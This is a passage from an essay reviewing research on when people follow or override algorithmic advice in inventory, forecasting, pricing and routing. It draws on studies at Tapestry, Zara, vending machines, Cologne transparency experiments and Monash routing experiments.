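Better evidence comes from an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025), in which participants estimated Airbnb prices, some of them with an algorithm's help. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports that participants took more of the advice when they were told the algorithm incorporated human expertise. The effect was strongest among people on fixed pay. This suggests that a human contribution can raise adoption even when the model isn't hard to understand. Sellers of algorithmic advice seem to share this view. Logg and colleagues note that they often go to great lengths to pass their advice off as purely human.

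Colleagues can also lower adoption. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (2023), a field study of a large ride-sharing platform, examined software that advised drivers where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when other drivers' actions contradicted it, or when it did not fit their own experience of a place at that time of day. What colleagues do may therefore matter as much to a driver as who helped to build the software.

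Like UPS's demonstration rides, social proof does not help users tell which recommendations to refuse. It still has some value, because experienced people can catch faults before a model goes into use, and a tested model may deserve more trust in general.

### Which difference mattered?

The two models differed in more than interpretability. The machine-learning model was more complex, used more than five times as many weeks of data, accounted for promotions and holidays, and had the support of respected colleagues. Any of these differences could have made allocators more willing to accept its recommendations.

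The difference in data is the biggest problem for the authors' interpretation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* cites earlier research which found that users may depart from advice when they think an algorithm ignores relevant costs or information. A three-week average does ignore relevant information. It cannot allow for next week's holiday, and it will recommend too much stock if a promotion has just ended. An allocator who corrects for these omissions is using private information properly, so some of what looked like overconfident troubleshooting may have been ordinary competence.

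The authors' answer to this is that the two models had a similar level of performance. If an allocator accepts a share a of the recommendations, the average result is

aF + (1 − a)O,

where F is the average result of the accepted recommendations and O the average result of the overrides. Suppose F and O are the same for both models, and that following the advice gives better results than overruling it. Then the model whose advice allocators accept less often will produce worse results, even though its advice is just as good.

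However, two models can be equally good on average but fail in different situations. The moving average might fail mostly after promotions, when an allocator can see the failure coming, while the machine-learning model fails unpredictably. A skilled allocator would then overrule the moving average more often and get better results. At Tapestry the results were worse, which suggests that overriding the moving average did harm on balance and counts against the idea that allocators were simply using good judgement.

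That still does not isolate interpretability as the cause. An allocator might make harmful overrides because the simple model was easy to make up stories about, because it looked too crude to trust, or because no colleague had vouched for it. The interviews support the first and last explanations, but the researchers held them to explain a result that already puzzled them, so the interviews suggest these mechanisms without testing them. Brown quotes the researchers as crediting the combination of peer involvement and a model that allocators could not interrogate. By that account, a company that only hid a model's workings should not expect the same effect.

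A stricter experiment would give all allocators the same recommendations, show only half of them how the model produced these, and separately vary whether they were told that colleagues had helped to build it. Laboratory inventory experiments that explain a simple method to only some participants come closer to this design.

The Tapestry result also provides little evidence about blind compliance, because Brown's account does not separate sound recommendations from unsound ones. If someone had entered a promotion in the wrong week, the machine-learning model might have recommended far too much stock, and the allocators' habit of not questioning it would have been expensive.

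It is uncertain whether an interpretable model would have helped the allocators catch such an error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments summarised by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, found that greater transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Wang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on loan applications is more encouraging. People and an algorithm evaluated applications together under four conditions, which varied how much information the decision required and whether people learned the algorithm's rationale. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports that the collaboration did better than either side alone in all four, and that it gained most when people noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm and used them to overrule flawed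 recommendations. This suggests that seeing a model's workings can help some people reject bad advice, but the allocators at Tapestry do not seem to have been among them.

### Letting people change a forecast

If colleagues' involvement helped at Tapestry, involving the operators themselves might help more, even without any explanation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants had a financial incentive to forecast well and chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. It found that participants who could modify the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm than those who could not, and performed better as a result.

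The preference held in all three studies, even when the rules severely restricted the changes participants could make. Small changes cannot correct much, so participants' main aim was probably not to correct the algorithm. Having some say in the result seems to have mattered to them for its own sake, without anyone having to explain a particular forecast.

A limit on changes also protects the company. If a person may move a forecast by at most d, the size of the error can grow or shrink by at most d. With an error of 20 units and a limit of 2, the final error lies between 18 and 22. A foolish change does little harm, but a change based on important information the algorithm lacks also does little good. The limit therefore looks like an effective, low-risk way to raise adoption, but it is close to useless for correcting a seriously wrong forecast.

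It is also harder to apply to a route. A forecast is a single number, and changing it slightly has a slight effect. But in the example of the house and the clinic, even the smallest possible change to the route, swapping the two stops, adds 6 km. A company that wanted to give drivers a limited say would have to limit how much worse a change could make the route. It would need to compute that difference and probably show it to the driver, who would then have something very close to a contrastive explanation.

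Participants in the studies chose between two sources of forecasts, whereas an allocator or driver decides on each recommendation in turn. Participants did better after choosing the algorithm because it forecast better than they did. If the algorithm had been poor, the same offer of control could have led them to use it and do worse.

### Vending machines and extra work

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested involvement among workers in a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines. He built an algorithm that chose which drinks each machine should stock to increase revenue. A summary from his university, HKUST (2023), says that the company operates in the Tokyo area and that the algorithm automated experimentation with the drinks selection.

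This kind of experiment can make good advice look bad. A machine holds a limited number of products, so trying a new drink means taking out one that already sells, and the new drink may well sell worse. The company learns how well it sells, but that knowledge is useful only later and perhaps in other machines. The recommendation can look as foolish to the worker filling the machine as driving past the house does to the van's driver.

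On average, workers were reluctant to follow the advice, although they had incentives to increase sales. HKUST (2022) reports that workers said following it meant more work. Even a worker who understands why a machine should have a new drink still has to carry it there and change the stock. A clearer explanation probably would not have persuaded these workers, but lighter work or better pay might have. Managers at Zara who overrode markdown advice also had aims that differed from those the software was designed to meet.

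Workers became more willing to follow the algorithm's advice once Kawaguchi integrated their own sales forecasts into the algorithm. They may have trusted the advice more because they had contributed to it, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But including a worker's forecast also changes the advice, which could also explain the result.

Suppose a machine's current drink sells 18 bottles a week. The algorithm expects a new tea to sell 30, and the worker expects 10. If the system gives both forecasts equal weight, the combined forecast for the tea is 20, so it recommends the change. If it gives three quarters of the weight to the worker, the combined forecast is 15, and it recommends keeping the current drink. The worker now follows the recommendation, but only because it has become the one that the worker wanted anyway. It also requires no extra work. (This weighting is an illustration,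 and Kawaguchi's method of combining forecasts may differ.)

One could separate these effects by comparing how often workers followed the same recommendation with and without their forecast as an input. The same doubt applies to UPS's penalty for unfamiliar routes. Moving the advice closer to workers' opinion improves it if their forecasts are accurate, but if they are inaccurate, the company gains adoption by making the advice worse.

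*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* also reports that workers conformed more where sales were more volatile, where there was less delegation and where their regret was higher. Regret in such problems usually means the revenue lost by not making the best choice, so the regret pattern suggests that workers with more to gain from advice were readier to take it. The volatility pattern fits Tapestry, where uncertainty accompanied acceptance of a model that nobody could check. Neither of these two patterns comes from the experimental part of the study, so other differences between workers or machines could explain them.

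### Using judgement before the calculation

An allocator who overrules a final quantity replaces the whole calculation with a judgement. The alternative is to let people change the inputs and leave the calculation to the software. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a large field experiment at a US car-parts chain. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports that letting people adjust the forecasts fed into the inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

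This is stronger evidence about correction than anything from Tapestry, because the researchers measured profit and people's adjustments changed what the system ordered. The pattern across products also makes sense, since a person's knowledge is more likely to add something when the algorithm has little sales history to use. But people corrected the data and left the objective unchanged. The gain came from letting them act on what they knew, which does not require an explanation of each order.

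Experiments by Flicker (2025) support the same conclusion. His method corrects a manager's forecast for typical biases and turns it into a probability distribution of demand, from which the system can set the order. Over eight experiments, this did better than both managers who placed orders directly and algorithms working without managers. In the handbag example, the allocator would enter the suspected coach party as a forecast of lower demand, and the system would calculate how much weight to give it. An allocator who had seen the coach could still influence the order, while one who had only guessed would do less damage.

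Users can also help shape an optimiser's objective, at least when they have the authority to set it. Lian and colleagues (2025) built an interactive optimiser for school start times in San Francisco, where planners had to balance bus costs, policy rules and the wishes of different groups. Officials explored thousands of nearly optimal timetables and worked out what they wanted as they compared them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports savings of $5 million a year and more satisfied stakeholders. This is a single case without a comparison group, and the officials were choosing a timetable for the whole district. Stock allocators and delivery drivers rarely have that much time or authority.

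## Inventory experiments: disclosing an algorithm's method or its missing information

Tapestry's two models differed in their data, their complexity and the colleagues behind them, so nobody could tell which difference put allocators off the simple rule. Researchers at the University of Cologne avoided this problem by giving everyone the same advice and telling only some people how an algorithm had produced it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong instead told people what information an algorithm used and left its calculations hidden.

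*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports Cologne experiments that grew out of a real optimiser, which the researchers had developed to help a large equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The company explained the method to its planners because it expected them to follow the tool more closely if they understood it. Planners in more than 80 country organisations now use the tool and say they appreciate the openness. The researchers ran the experiments because they still did not know whether openness makes planners follow the advice more often.

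### Packing parts for a bicycle repair

The researchers first surveyed 450 students in an operations management class. About 94% said they would like an algorithm's advice on a managerial task, and about as many wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

The same class then did a stocking task. A bicycle repair needs exactly one of 15 parts, each with a known weight and a known chance of being the one needed. The student chooses which parts to carry without exceeding a weight limit. If pᵢ is the chance that the repair needs part i, wᵢ is the part's weight, W is the limit, and xᵢ is 1 for a part the student takes and 0 otherwise, the problem is to

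maximise Σ pᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ W.

Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem. A simple heuristic ranks the parts by chance per unit of weight and takes them in that order for as long as they fit. Here is a small version with four parts and a limit of 800 g.

| Part | Chance that the repair needs it | Weight | Chance per 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner tube | 20% | 100 g | 20 |
| Chain | 30% | 300 g | 10 |
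| Brake cable | 15% | 200 g | 7.5 |
| Tyre | 35% | 700 g | 5 |

The heuristic selects the tube, chain and cable, which together weigh 600 g and cover 65% of repairs. Someone who starts with the part most likely to be needed takes the tyre, then has room only for the tube, and covers 55%.

Every student saw the chances, the weights and the algorithm's selection in each of 15 rounds, and earned bonus credit for good results. Of the 541 students who finished, 238 also received a detailed explanation of the ranking rule. Students without the explanation adopted the advice in full 76.9% of the time. A student who swapped even one part counted as not having followed the advice. The adoption rate was 7.6 percentage points lower among students who received the explanation, with a standard error of 3 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

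The heuristic happened to give the best possible selection in all 15 rounds, so the students who changed its selections had nothing to gain. It would not do so with every set of chances. If the chances were 48% for the tyre, 16% for the tube, 24% for the chain and 12% for the cable, the heuristic would still pick the three light parts and cover 52% of repairs, when the tyre and tube would cover 64%. A student who knew the heuristic therefore had a fair reason to be wary of it in general, but could check a particular selection by adding up the chances and comparing the total with that of another selection.

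The explanation also lowered students' opinion of the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, they rated its technical competence 5.3 on average with the explanation and 5.7 without it, and its reliability 4.6 with the explanation and 5.0 without it. The explanation hardly changed how understandable they found the algorithm. Students may have assumed they knew roughly what such an algorithm did, and then found that it did less than they had imagined.

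### The same forecast with two explanations

The spare-parts task tested only a simple method. To compare it with a complex one, Haubitz and colleagues recruited 509 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at charts of demand for ten products over ten periods and forecast demand for the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. They earned more money if their final forecasts were more accurate.

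All participants received the same ten recommendations. One group learned only that an algorithm had made them. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. A third group read about a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, and received the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast).

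Someone who first forecasts 900 units, sees a recommendation of 1,000 and settles on 950 has a weight of 0.5, or 50%.

| What participants learned about the method | Weight on advice | Average error (units) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 111.2 | 3.65 |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 135.0 | 6.36 |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 106.8 | 4.64 |

People understood the average best but used it least. The algorithm's error was 66.2 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying its advice. Explaining the neural network led people to give its advice more weight, but the improvement in their accuracy was not statistically significant.

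The same four researchers published a longer version, *The risk of algorithm transparency*, in Production and Operations Management (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022). In it, participants with no explanation ignored the advice in 23% of their decisions, compared with 42% for those who knew it was an average. The share who adopted the advice outright hardly changed, at 19% and 17%. The explanation seems to have led some people to dismiss the forecast altogether.

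Both versions of the paper attribute this to disappointment. Participants who saw an explanation rated the method's complexity relative to the task, with 4 meaning appropriate. Below 4, each one-point drop in the rating was associated with about 15 percentage points less weight on the advice. Above 4, the rating made no significant difference, so participants did not discount advice from an algorithm because it seemed too complicated. However, participants gave these ratings after making their final forecasts, and some may have justified ignoring the advice by calling the method too simple.

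Participants may also have had good reason to distrust the average. They did not know how demand behaved, and if it had been rising, an average of past periods would have been too low. In a second experiment, reported in the journal version, Lehmann and colleagues told everyone at the outset that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which makes an average an obviously sensible choice. Explaining the average then no longer reduced its use significantly, and errors were almost the same with the explanation (121.1) as without it (118.1). The two experiments took place more than a year apart with different participants, so the comparison between them is not randomised. Still, the results suggest that a company using a simple method could explain why it is enough, which seems better than hiding the method.

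These results bear mainly on adoption, because the advice was always good and following it more closely was always an improvement. The explanations described the method in general, so they would have been the same if the forecasts had been bad. The participants also had no information about the products that the algorithm lacked. The researchers point out that when each side has information the other lacks, following the advice is not enough.

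### One weight for every product

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, examine exactly that situation. They expected people to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and to use the same weight whether or not they knew something useful. They call this naive advice weighting. If A is the algorithm's forecast, H the person's own forecast and w a fixed weight between 0 and 1, the final forecast F is

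F = wA + (1 − w)H.

Suppose a shop manager gives both forecasts equal weight, so w is 0.5. For ice lollies, the manager knows a festival is coming, but the algorithm has no record of it. For batteries, the manager has no extra information and has misread the sales chart. The best forecast in the table is the one somebody with all the facts would make.

| Product | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's own forecast | Final forecast | Best forecast | Error | Weight that would have been right |
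|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice lollies | 100 | 160 | 130 | 150 | 20 | 1/6 |
| Batteries | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.5, the manager follows the algorithm too much for ice lollies and too little for batteries. No other fixed weight gets both forecasts right. A weight of 1/6 makes the ice-lolly forecast perfect but the battery forecast about 17 too low, while a weight of 1 makes the battery forecast perfect but the ice-lolly forecast 50 too low. To get both right, the manager has to know for which product to depart from the algorithm.

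Averaging two forecasts can work well, especially when their errors differ. If one is 10 too high and the other 10 too low, their average is exactly right. But the manager's battery forecast came from the same sales history that the algorithm had already used. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model how people imperfectly combine their private information with a recommendation. One of the two main forces in their model is how much the recommendation adds to what the person already knows. A likely mistake is "correlation neglect", a term in the paper's subtitle that means treating two overlapping sources as if they were independent.

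Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their prediction in an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. As expected, people tended towards a constant weight, and this increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

An average weight across many decisions would hide this mistake. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a forecasting experiment from 2026, estimates that people put a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI and 0.55 on either a personal AI or a human expert. A weight of 0.65 could mean that people moved about two thirds of the way to the advice every time, or that they adopted it completely in 65% of similar cases and ignored it in the rest, which might be excellent judgement. The estimates also depend on the measure. When the researchers instead averaged how far participants moved towards the advice, leaving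 out cases where the two forecasts were already close, the figure for personal AI fell to 0.41.

Research on fact-checking offers some evidence on why people hold on to their own forecasts when they have nothing to add. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information and less because they doubted the AI. If shop managers are similar, explaining the algorithm's method better would address the smaller part of the problem.

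### Showing what the algorithm leaves out

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested what they call feature transparency, which means disclosing the inputs an algorithm uses, such as past sales, price or the time of year. This helped people better judge how to depart from the algorithm's predictions and reduced prediction error by 25%. It works even if the calculation stays hidden.

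A list of the algorithm's inputs would help the shop manager decide which forecasts to change. If the list contains past sales and prices but no local events, the manager has a good reason to raise the ice-lolly forecast for the festival, but no such reason to change the battery forecast. The list also prevents double counting. If the algorithm already accounted for the festival, it would recommend 150, and a manager who added another 50 would order far too many ice lollies.

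A third experiment went further by encouraging people to stop averaging and use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's figure. This reduced error by 34%. In place of the weighted average, the final forecast becomes

F = A + d,

where d is the person's estimate of what the missing information is worth. If the manager thinks the festival will add 45 sales, the ice-lolly forecast is 145, which is only 5 too low. For batteries d is zero, so the forecast is 100 and exactly right. The manager's forecast of 80, which came from misreading the chart, no longer plays any part.

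*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* had already reached a similar conclusion theoretically. It considers a company that uses people's judgement as an input to its algorithm, and proposes asking them how much the algorithm should adjust for what they know instead of asking for a complete forecast. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, because people's judgements contain random error. A complete forecast includes any mistakes the person made in reading the sales history, which the algorithm has already analysed. A company could also keep the answers to improve the algorithm.

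The remedy can fail if the manager overestimates the effect of the missing information. A manager who thinks the festival will add 80 sales would forecast 180, an error of 30, which is worse than the error of 20 from averaging. It can also fail if the information isn't real. A Tapestry allocator who invented a coach party to explain a week of high sales could see that coach parties aren't on the list of inputs and feel justified in making the same bad override.

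An optimiser may also use far more inputs than an operator has time to read, so somebody has to choose which to show, often without knowing what the operator already knows. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses this choice mathematically. It distinguishes "sophisticated" people from "naive" ones, who draw the wrong conclusions from what they see. For sophisticated people, the display that would be best for someone with no private information also gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever they turn out to know, because extra knowledge can only help someone who uses it properly. This proof does not hold for naive people. Naivety in this sense may differ from naive advice weighting, but the participants who averaged at a constant weight were hardly using their information properly. Companies would therefore be wise to test a list of inputs on the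 people who will use it.

The results of Agarwal and colleagues suggest a different solution: let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. In their fact-checking setting, dividing the work this way did almost as well without showing people the predictions. This approach could work badly for stock, though, because an algorithm calculates its confidence from the data it has. Steady past sales might make it very confident about ice lollies in the week of the festival, and the manager would then never see the one forecast that needed changing.

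### When the advice is a selection or a route

Most of these results concern forecasts, which are single numbers. An optimiser usually recommends a plan, and a correction such as adding 45 has no simple equivalent for a plan. The bicycle parts show what an operator would have to do.

Suppose a mechanic knows that sharp flints cover the roads near the customer's house. The flints raise the chance that the tyre is the part needed from 35% to 61%, and lower the chances of the other parts to 12% for the tube, 18% for the chain and 9% for the cable. The algorithm has no data on roads, so it still recommends the tube, chain and cable, which are now enough for only 39% of repairs.

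A note that the algorithm uses average failure rates and has no information about roads would show the mechanic which figure to doubt, but not what to carry instead. Disclosing the method helps here too, because a mechanic who knows the ranking rule can work out that the tyre now offers 8.7 per 100 g, second after the tube, and that the two together weigh exactly 800 g. They cover 73% of repairs.

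Without the flints, knowing the rule would only help the mechanic judge whether ranking parts by chance and weight is a good method. In the Cologne class, that kind of knowledge made students follow good advice less. Explaining the method is therefore more likely to help operators who have a specific fact to put into it, and listing the inputs helps them recognise such a fact.

Of the two disclosures, the list is more promising for reducing blind compliance, because it can warn an operator when a recommendation fails to account for something important. The 25% fall in error is encouraging, but it combines the effects of people following the algorithm less when it lacked information and more when it didn't. Neither disclosure would reveal a badly chosen objective, since everyone in these experiments agreed on what a good forecast or selection was.

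The mechanic can redo the ranking on paper because there are four parts and one simple rule. A van driver who knows that a customer always waits at the gate has similar knowledge, but can't work out the best sequence for a hundred stops by hand. That knowledge is useful mainly if the software accepts a shorter delivery time and computes a new route.

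## Zara: markdown advice and managers with a different objective

The participants in the inventory experiments agreed on what a good forecast was, but managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, priced with a different goal from the one its software was designed for. Zara ends each season with a clearance sale, usually lasting ten to twelve weeks. Its optimiser recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue over the whole sale, but managers were used to setting prices so that the stock ran out.

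Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe the optimiser they built with Zara's pricing team. It forecasts demand at each permitted price for a group of products in one country, such as women's blazers in Belgium. It then searches for the prices that earn the most by the end of the sale, including what a liquidator pays for the leftovers. Prices may only fall, and once products share a price, they must continue to do so. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers responded to the recommendations.

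One manager per country decided the markdowns, with help from a small committee. Before the optimiser, managers relied on a weekly report that estimated how long the stock in each price category would last by dividing the remaining stock by its current rate of sale. If the stock would outlast the sale period, the manager usually cut the price. Managers had no official target but generally hoped to sell at least 90% of the stock.

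### Two weeks left and 110 jackets

Here is an example with invented numbers. A shop has 110 jackets and two weeks of the sale left. It sold 50 last week at €30 each. The manager can keep the price at €30 or cut it to €20, but can't raise it again after a cut. A liquidator will pay €5 for each jacket left at the end.

| Price in week 1 | Price in week 2 | Sold in week 1 | Sold in week 2 | Left over | Total revenue |
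|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | €30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | €2,300 |
| €30 | €20 | 50 | 40 | 20 | €2,400 |
| €20 | €20 | 70 | 40 | 0 | €2,200 |

The run-out time is 110/50, or 2.2 weeks, so a manager who follows the old rule cuts the price to €20 immediately and sells every jacket. The optimiser recommends no markdown until the second week. This plan earns €200 more but leaves 20 jackets unsold. The early cut earns less because the shop gives up €10 on each of the 50 jackets it would have sold at €30 anyway.

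Maximising revenue sometimes means cutting prices sooner. When Zara tried the optimiser in early 2009, Caro and Gallien found that it discounted the more expensive clothes in Belgium slightly faster at first than the manual method would have. It kept prices higher for the cheaper clothes in Ireland.

### How managers used the advice

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had data on 374,366 pricing decisions for women's clothing, covering seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. The data covered 56 countries at first and 84 by the end. Zara owned the stores in 34 of the original countries, and a separate company ran them as franchises in the other 22. Managers of Zara's own stores had to use the software but could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it altogether.

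The study counts a recommendation as followed only if the manager's final price matched it exactly. It measures the size of an override separately, as a percentage of the recommended price. The authors acknowledge that a match does not prove the software persuaded the manager, who may already have had that price in mind.

| Manager's price in winter 2010 | Own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Same as recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
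| Lower | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price the optimiser recommended keeping. They also overrode it more often when stock was selling slowly. Each extra week of run-out time raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point in both types of country, after adjusting for differences between weeks, product groups and countries. This pattern fits the old rule, and the researchers attribute it to managers' attachment to that rule and to the prominence of stock figures on the screen. But slow sales can also mean that the optimiser's last forecast was too high, which would give a manager a sensible reason to doubt the next one.

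About 42% of the overrides in Zara's own stores set a higher price than the optimiser recommended, which would normally slow sales, so a wish to clear stock cannot explain all the overrides. Workload may have played a part, because managers had to set hundreds of prices each week and could save work by merging categories. Each additional category in a product group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely in own-store countries and 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries, although the franchise result is statistically weaker. Some busy managers may have returned to their old method, while others may have accepted the software's prices.

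The software also gave managers something close to a contrastive explanation from the start. It showed a revenue forecast for its recommended price and recalculated it when the manager entered a different one. In the jacket example, the forecast would have fallen from €2,400 to €2,200. Managers nevertheless overrode 39% of the recommendations in own-store countries and 54% in franchise countries. The study does not report how many of them looked at the forecasts, but offering this comparison was clearly not enough to make adoption high. A manager who cares mainly about leftover jackets will not find a revenue figure very persuasive.

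The comparison also depends on trusting the forecast. During the trial in Ireland, the pricing team overrode the optimiser for one group of clothes, and the forecast for the team's own prices turned out 35% too high. The team concluded that the optimiser was recommending high prices because it overestimated demand, and in later weeks rejected its advice for that group whenever it differed from their own judgement.

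### Two changes to the screen

Zara tied managers' incentive pay to revenue and expected them to follow the optimiser of their own accord. When they didn't, it changed what the screen displayed. Both changes used a measure called Y:

Y = 100 × (revenue from the sale + revenue from liquidation) / value of the starting stock at regular prices.

The value of the starting stock is fixed, so maximising Y is the same as maximising revenue. If the jackets originally cost €40, the optimiser's plan gives a Y of 54.5 over the two weeks and the manager's plan gives 50.

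In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers their Y so far for each product group. This showed them their past results on the objective but did not explain the algorithm. Adoption in franchise countries rose by only one or two points relative to own-store countries, which could easily have been due to chance.

A year later, Zara added the manager's own Y from the same week of the previous year. A manager with a Y of 50 could now compare it with last year's 54, for instance. Adoption in franchise countries rose by 9.4 to 9.6 points relative to own-store countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say the second change made the measure more interpretable but, unlike the simple model at Tapestry, the new screen showed nothing more about how the optimiser chose a price.

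Zara introduced each change for all managers at once, so the study had no untreated group. Instead, it compared the change in franchise countries with the change in own-store countries over the same period. Managers of Zara's own stores had helped to shape the new screen, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* reports that they had begun to consider Y before it appeared there. If the changes also affected these managers, the comparison understates the effect on franchises. However, franchise managers started well behind and may have been catching up anyway. The study adjusts for the number of sales in which each manager had used the software, but something else could have changed for franchises that summer.

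The second change raised adoption most, by 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the advice least. Adoption fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this narrowing would happen by chance, because unusually low or high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that would not explain the average rise. The authors doubt that the new screen merely reminded managers to use the software, because then the first change should have worked too. They still call their results on both changes preliminary.

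If the second change did raise adoption, managers may have understood the objective better, or they may have disliked falling behind last year's figure. Either way, the change offered little protection against bad advice, because Y measures past sales and would be the same whether this week's recommendation was sound or based on a faulty forecast. Average adoption also remained below 70%.

### Did the overrides cost money?

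The published evidence linking overrides to revenue consists of two charts that plot each country's adoption against its final Y, with the revenue values disguised. Adoption and Y both rose overall between winter 2010 and winter 2013. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) makes the stronger claim that deviating more often led managers to achieve less revenue.

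The charts cannot establish that. Managers overrode the optimiser more when stock sold slowly, and slow sales reduce revenue whatever the manager does. A country with unpopular stock could therefore have many overrides and a low Y even if the overrides did no harm.

The 2009 trial is better evidence. Belgium used the optimiser for 12 groups of women's clothing and the manual method for the other eight, and Ireland did the reverse. Caro and Gallien compared both countries with seven others in western Europe that used only the manual method. They estimated that the optimiser raised Y by about 2.9 points. Y had historically averaged roughly 50, so this was a 5.8% increase in clearance revenue. Managers and the pricing committee could reject the optimiser's prices, but rarely did.

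This is good evidence that the optimiser earned more than the old method, but it does not show which overrides were mistakes. The trial also measured the optimiser's performance by Y, the quantity it maximises, so it could not show whether Zara valued something that Y leaves out.

### Who was wrong?

There are good reasons to think that the managers, like the optimiser, were trying to maximise revenue. Zara paid them according to revenue and used Y as its main measure of a sale's success. Selling out early did not let a manager end the sale sooner, and the optimiser already included what the liquidator would pay for leftovers. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the overrides were not caused by a mismatch between the software's objective and the managers' costs or incentives.

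However, unsold clothes take up space that the new collection could use. Caro and Gallien acknowledge this and say the cost of the space is difficult to estimate. Zara instead reduced the number of different prices as the sale went on, so that shops could pack the remaining stock together. It could also limit leftover stock where disposal was expensive. These measures are only rough substitutes for the cost of the space. The optimiser also ignores customers who delay buying because they expect a lower price.

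In the jacket example, the optimiser's plan earns €200 more but leaves 20 more jackets unsold, so the manager's plan is better only if each leftover jacket costs Zara more than €10 in ways the optimiser doesn't count. The manager would be wrong if that cost were €4, but if it were €15, the manager would be right and the objective would need to change, as it did when UPS added a penalty for unfamiliar routes.

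In *Essays on Social and Behavioral Aspects of Apparel Supply Chains*, Saez de Tejada Cuenca fitted several models to the prices managers set before they had the optimiser. A model in which managers wanted revenue but were also averse to losses explained those prices 11% better than one in which they wanted only revenue, and several times better than one in which they wanted only to minimise stock. These results are preliminary and come from a very small dataset, but they suggest that managers cared more about revenue than the contrast with the optimiser implies. They don't settle who was right, because prices alone cannot show whether a manager who dislikes leftovers is biased or is allowing for a real cost. Software that infers an objective from people's behaviour has the same difficulty.

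Zara could look for the missing cost directly. If managers were protecting display space, they should clear stock more aggressively where space is short or the new collection is selling well. If they were following a habit, they should respond to run-out time similarly everywhere. Zara could also tell managers that a markdown would cost €200 and clear 20 jackets, then ask why they still wanted it. If a manager could name a cost that the finance department recognised, the objective would be at fault. A manager who dropped the markdown had probably been following the old rule.

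The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning some product groups to the optimiser's prices and others to the managers' prices. Zara would then need to compare profit across the whole shop, including sales of the new collection and staff time. If the optimiser still did better, there would be a strong case that the managers had been mistaken. If it raised Y but lowered total profit, the managers would have been right to resist it.

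### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment of roughly this kind at a car-parts retailer. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from shops, and merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random selection of shops and the merchants' decision in the rest, then compared profits.

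On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the merchants' private information was more useful where there was little sales history. The dissertation *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found a similar pattern among salespeople who set prices for business customers. A model usually earned more, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

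Overriding the stocking tool's final decision lowered profit, whereas adjusting the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised it on average, though the pattern across products was similar. The two experiments tested different decisions, so where people intervened may not explain the difference. Still, a retailer with results like these could let merchants overrule the tool for growing products and ask for specific evidence before they keep a declining one. The retailer would learn more from that evidence than from a target for overall adoption.

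## Monash routing experiments: watching the solver and changing its answer

Zara's managers could enter their own price and see what the software predicted it would earn, but the published studies did not test whether this helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Two laboratory experiments at Monash University in Melbourne tested something similar for routes. In the first, Liu and colleagues let people watch an optimiser's search, which led them to trust an optimiser that produced bad routes. In the second, they let people change the routes, which helped them recognise a mediocre optimiser.

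### Routes of known quality

In both experiments, a company sends electricians from a depot to its customers. Each job takes a fixed time and has to happen within the customer's time window, and the objective is to minimise the total distance. Participants saw a map of the routes, a timetable with a row for each electrician, and the distance driven.

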